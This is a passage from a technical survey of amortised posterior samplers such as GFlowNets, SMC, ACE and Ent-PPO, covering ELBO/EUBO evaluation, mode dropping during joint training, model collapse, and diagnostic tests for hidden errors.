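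The EUBO requires samples from the true posterior. These are available for test problems, but usually not for a scientist's real question.

### Recent samplers, tested with fixed rewards

Sequential Monte Carlo, the staged search that McNamara and colleagues run without the learned sampler, can also use one. *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned sampler to propose the moves, then trains it on the resulting samples. It also keeps a replay buffer of old samples, each weighted to correct for how often the sampler proposed it at the time.

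The table gives results for a mixture of 40 clusters in two and five dimensions, averaged over five runs. A higher ELBO and a lower EUBO are better.

| Training | ELBO, 2-D | EUBO, 2-D | ELBO, 5-D | EUBO, 5-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | −2.29 | 273.10 | −5.19 | 3,156.7 |
| With weighted replay | −2.37 | 0.88 | −4.48 | 1,183.3 |
| With sequential Monte Carlo | −1.62 | 1.06 | −10.56 | 30.1 |
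| With both | −2.44 | 0.89 | −11.46 | 2.3 |

Someone who judged these samplers by the ELBO in five dimensions would reject the version with both additions, although it covers the clusters far better than the others. The additions don't always help. On a ten-dimensional funnel-shaped target, sequential Monte Carlo alone raised the EUBO from 8.33 to 41.54, while weighted replay alone lowered it to 1.53.

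Another approach trains a second sampler to look for what the first one misses. Two methods from 2025 reward the second sampler for finding novel objects or objects on which the first has a high loss. Dall'Antonia and colleagues argue that these signals can lead it back to regions the first sampler already covers well. Their method, ACE, counts an object as under-sampled if the reward implied by the first sampler's probabilities is below a set fraction α of the actual reward. Using a training condition called divergent trajectory balance, the second sampler learns to draw only under-sampled objects, favouring those with high rewards.

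Suppose the first sampler in the harvest example draws "drought alone" once in a thousand times and estimates Z as 0.18. The implied reward is 0.18 × 0.001 = 0.00018, and the actual reward is 0.02. With α = 0.2, "drought alone" counts as under-sampled if its implied reward is below 0.004, so the second sampler would concentrate on it. But the second sampler would not concentrate on an explanation that the first drew at a quarter of the correct rate.

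In a search through about 10^13 short peptides, ACE found roughly ten times as many distinct peptides with a predicted 95% chance of killing microbes as earlier methods did. Like the earlier peptide tests, this shows that the search is wider but doesn't show that it samples peptides in the correct proportions. ACE also wouldn't help with explanation B after the faulty M-step, because the reward itself would have changed and neither explanation would count as under-sampled.

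Policy-gradient training addresses a different problem, the need to learn Z. With a fixed reward, the sampler can approach the posterior by raising the ELBO, which doesn't require knowing Z. *Proximal Policy Optimization* does this with Ent-PPO, an adaptation of the reinforcement learning method PPO. Ordinary PPO with only a final reward converges on the single highest-reward object. Ent-PPO also rewards randomness in the sampler's choices, by exactly the amount that makes it optimal to sample objects in proportion to their reward.

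On the Ising grid, the gap between the two bounds was 0.35 for Ent-PPO and 0.55 for trajectory balance at the higher temperature, and 0.03 and 0.04 at the lower one. On a larger task, building molecules atom by atom, trajectory balance matched Ent-PPO's ELBO but appeared, from its EUBO, to have dropped modes. Ent-PPO trains on the sampler's recent paths, so it might not recover a mode once the sampler has stopped producing it.

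*Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) divides objects into groups by a simple property, such as size, and requires the sampler to learn each group separately. Each group has its own learned estimate of Z, which determines how often training visits it, though some visits go to groups chosen at random. In a test with 256 positions on a line and three groups, a single GFlowNet needed over three times as many training steps as the mixture. For generating sets, the mixture reached the same accuracy in less than half as many iterations, with a similar running time per step.

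The grouping guarantees attention to every group, but not to every object inside it. If the harvest theories were grouped by their number of causes, "fungus alone" and "drought alone" would share a group, and the sampler could still miss "drought alone". Some groupings are also impractical because deciding whether a half-built object can still reach its group is NP-complete in general.

The reported tests of all these methods used fixed rewards. In joint training, each M-step would make the replay buffer's weights outdated, along with ACE's record of what is under-sampled and the mixture's estimates of Z. The buffer could be corrected by multiplying each sample's weight by the ratio of its new reward to its old one, but this requires rescoring every stored sample. Policy-gradient training has less to correct because it doesn't store an estimate of Z, although the network it uses to reduce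 gradient noise would also need updating. It is therefore a plausible remedy for lag, but these tests haven't shown that it works.

### How this differs from model collapse

Training on generated data can also damage a model that has no separate sampler. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) trained each generation of a model on output from the previous one. Rare events disappeared first, and the output of later generations varied much less than the original data.

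Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the outcome depends on whether the real data are kept. In a linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the generated data accumulate alongside the real data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Experiments with language and image models showed the same contrast.

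Joint training falls between these cases. Each M-step pairs a real observation x with a generated explanation z. The real observations are reused in every round, so the likelihood falls if the world model stops predicting an unusual one. The explanations have no comparable check. In the two-explanation example, the model can still predict x well after B has disappeared.

One explanation can disappear even if the sampler is exact. Suppose there are 20 observations and the prior for A starts at one half. Each round draws one explanation per observation from the exact posterior and sets the prior to A's share. By chance, that share might be 11 out of 20, which becomes the prior for the next round. These random changes accumulate until one explanation is gone. This takes about 28 rounds on average, according to the same mathematics that describes how gene variants disappear from small populations.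 With 1,000 observations, it takes about 1,400 rounds on average. Smaller M-steps would slow the drift further.

Memoised wake-sleep and TRICE keep old explanations, but this is only partly like keeping real data, because the sampler generated those explanations too. Keeping a set of observations whose explanations people have established independently is closer. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 observations have confirmed explanations, half A and half B, and the sampler is exact for the rest. Each M-step then moves the prior on A a tenth of the way to one half. A prior of 0.9 falls to about 0.51 in 35 rounds, and even a prior of 1 falls to 0.95 after one round, so B becomes possible again.

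### Tests that could reveal a hidden error

Dreams can test a sampler as well as train it, because they come with the exact posterior samples that the EUBO needs. A large gap between the EUBO and the ELBO on the same dreams would show that the sampler lags behind the model or has dropped a mode. After the faulty M-step in the two-explanation example, however, the gap would be zero, because the sampler matches the model's posterior.

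Testing the world model requires explanations from outside the training loop. For one of its molecule tasks, *Proximal Policy Optimization* uses 893 known molecules to check whether the sampler gives them reasonable probabilities. Confirmed explanations, or theories that scientists already take seriously, could be used the same way if training never used them, although such a test covers only the examples on its list.

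Repeated training from different starting points can show which conclusions the data support. In the two-explanation example, one run might end with a prior of 0.9 for A and another with 0.3, although both predict the data equally well. The grammar experiments similarly produced nearly equal likelihoods but quite different trees. *Particle GFlowNets* (da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou, 2026) uses a related statistic called R-hat, which compares the variation between MCMC chains with the variation within them. It restarts the chains when R-hat exceeds a threshold. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since chains or training runs can all miss the same mode.

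A more direct test is to reset a learned preference and see whether the data become less probable. When A and B fit equally well, changing the prior from 0.9 back to one half leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data did not support the preference. If B instead makes each of 1,000 observations 1.2 times as probable as A does, the best prior puts all its probability on B. Resetting that prior to one half lowers the log-likelihood by about 87, which is strong evidence for the preference. For a large model, the test would require retraining the sampler after the reset, because the old sampler would favour the old prior.

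If A and B fit all existing observations equally well, only a new kind of observation can distinguish them. Suppose an experiment could produce a result that is nine times as probable under B as under A. If the learned prior is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, that result would make them equally probable. But if the prior for A is 1, the probability of B would stay at zero no matter how many times the result occurred.
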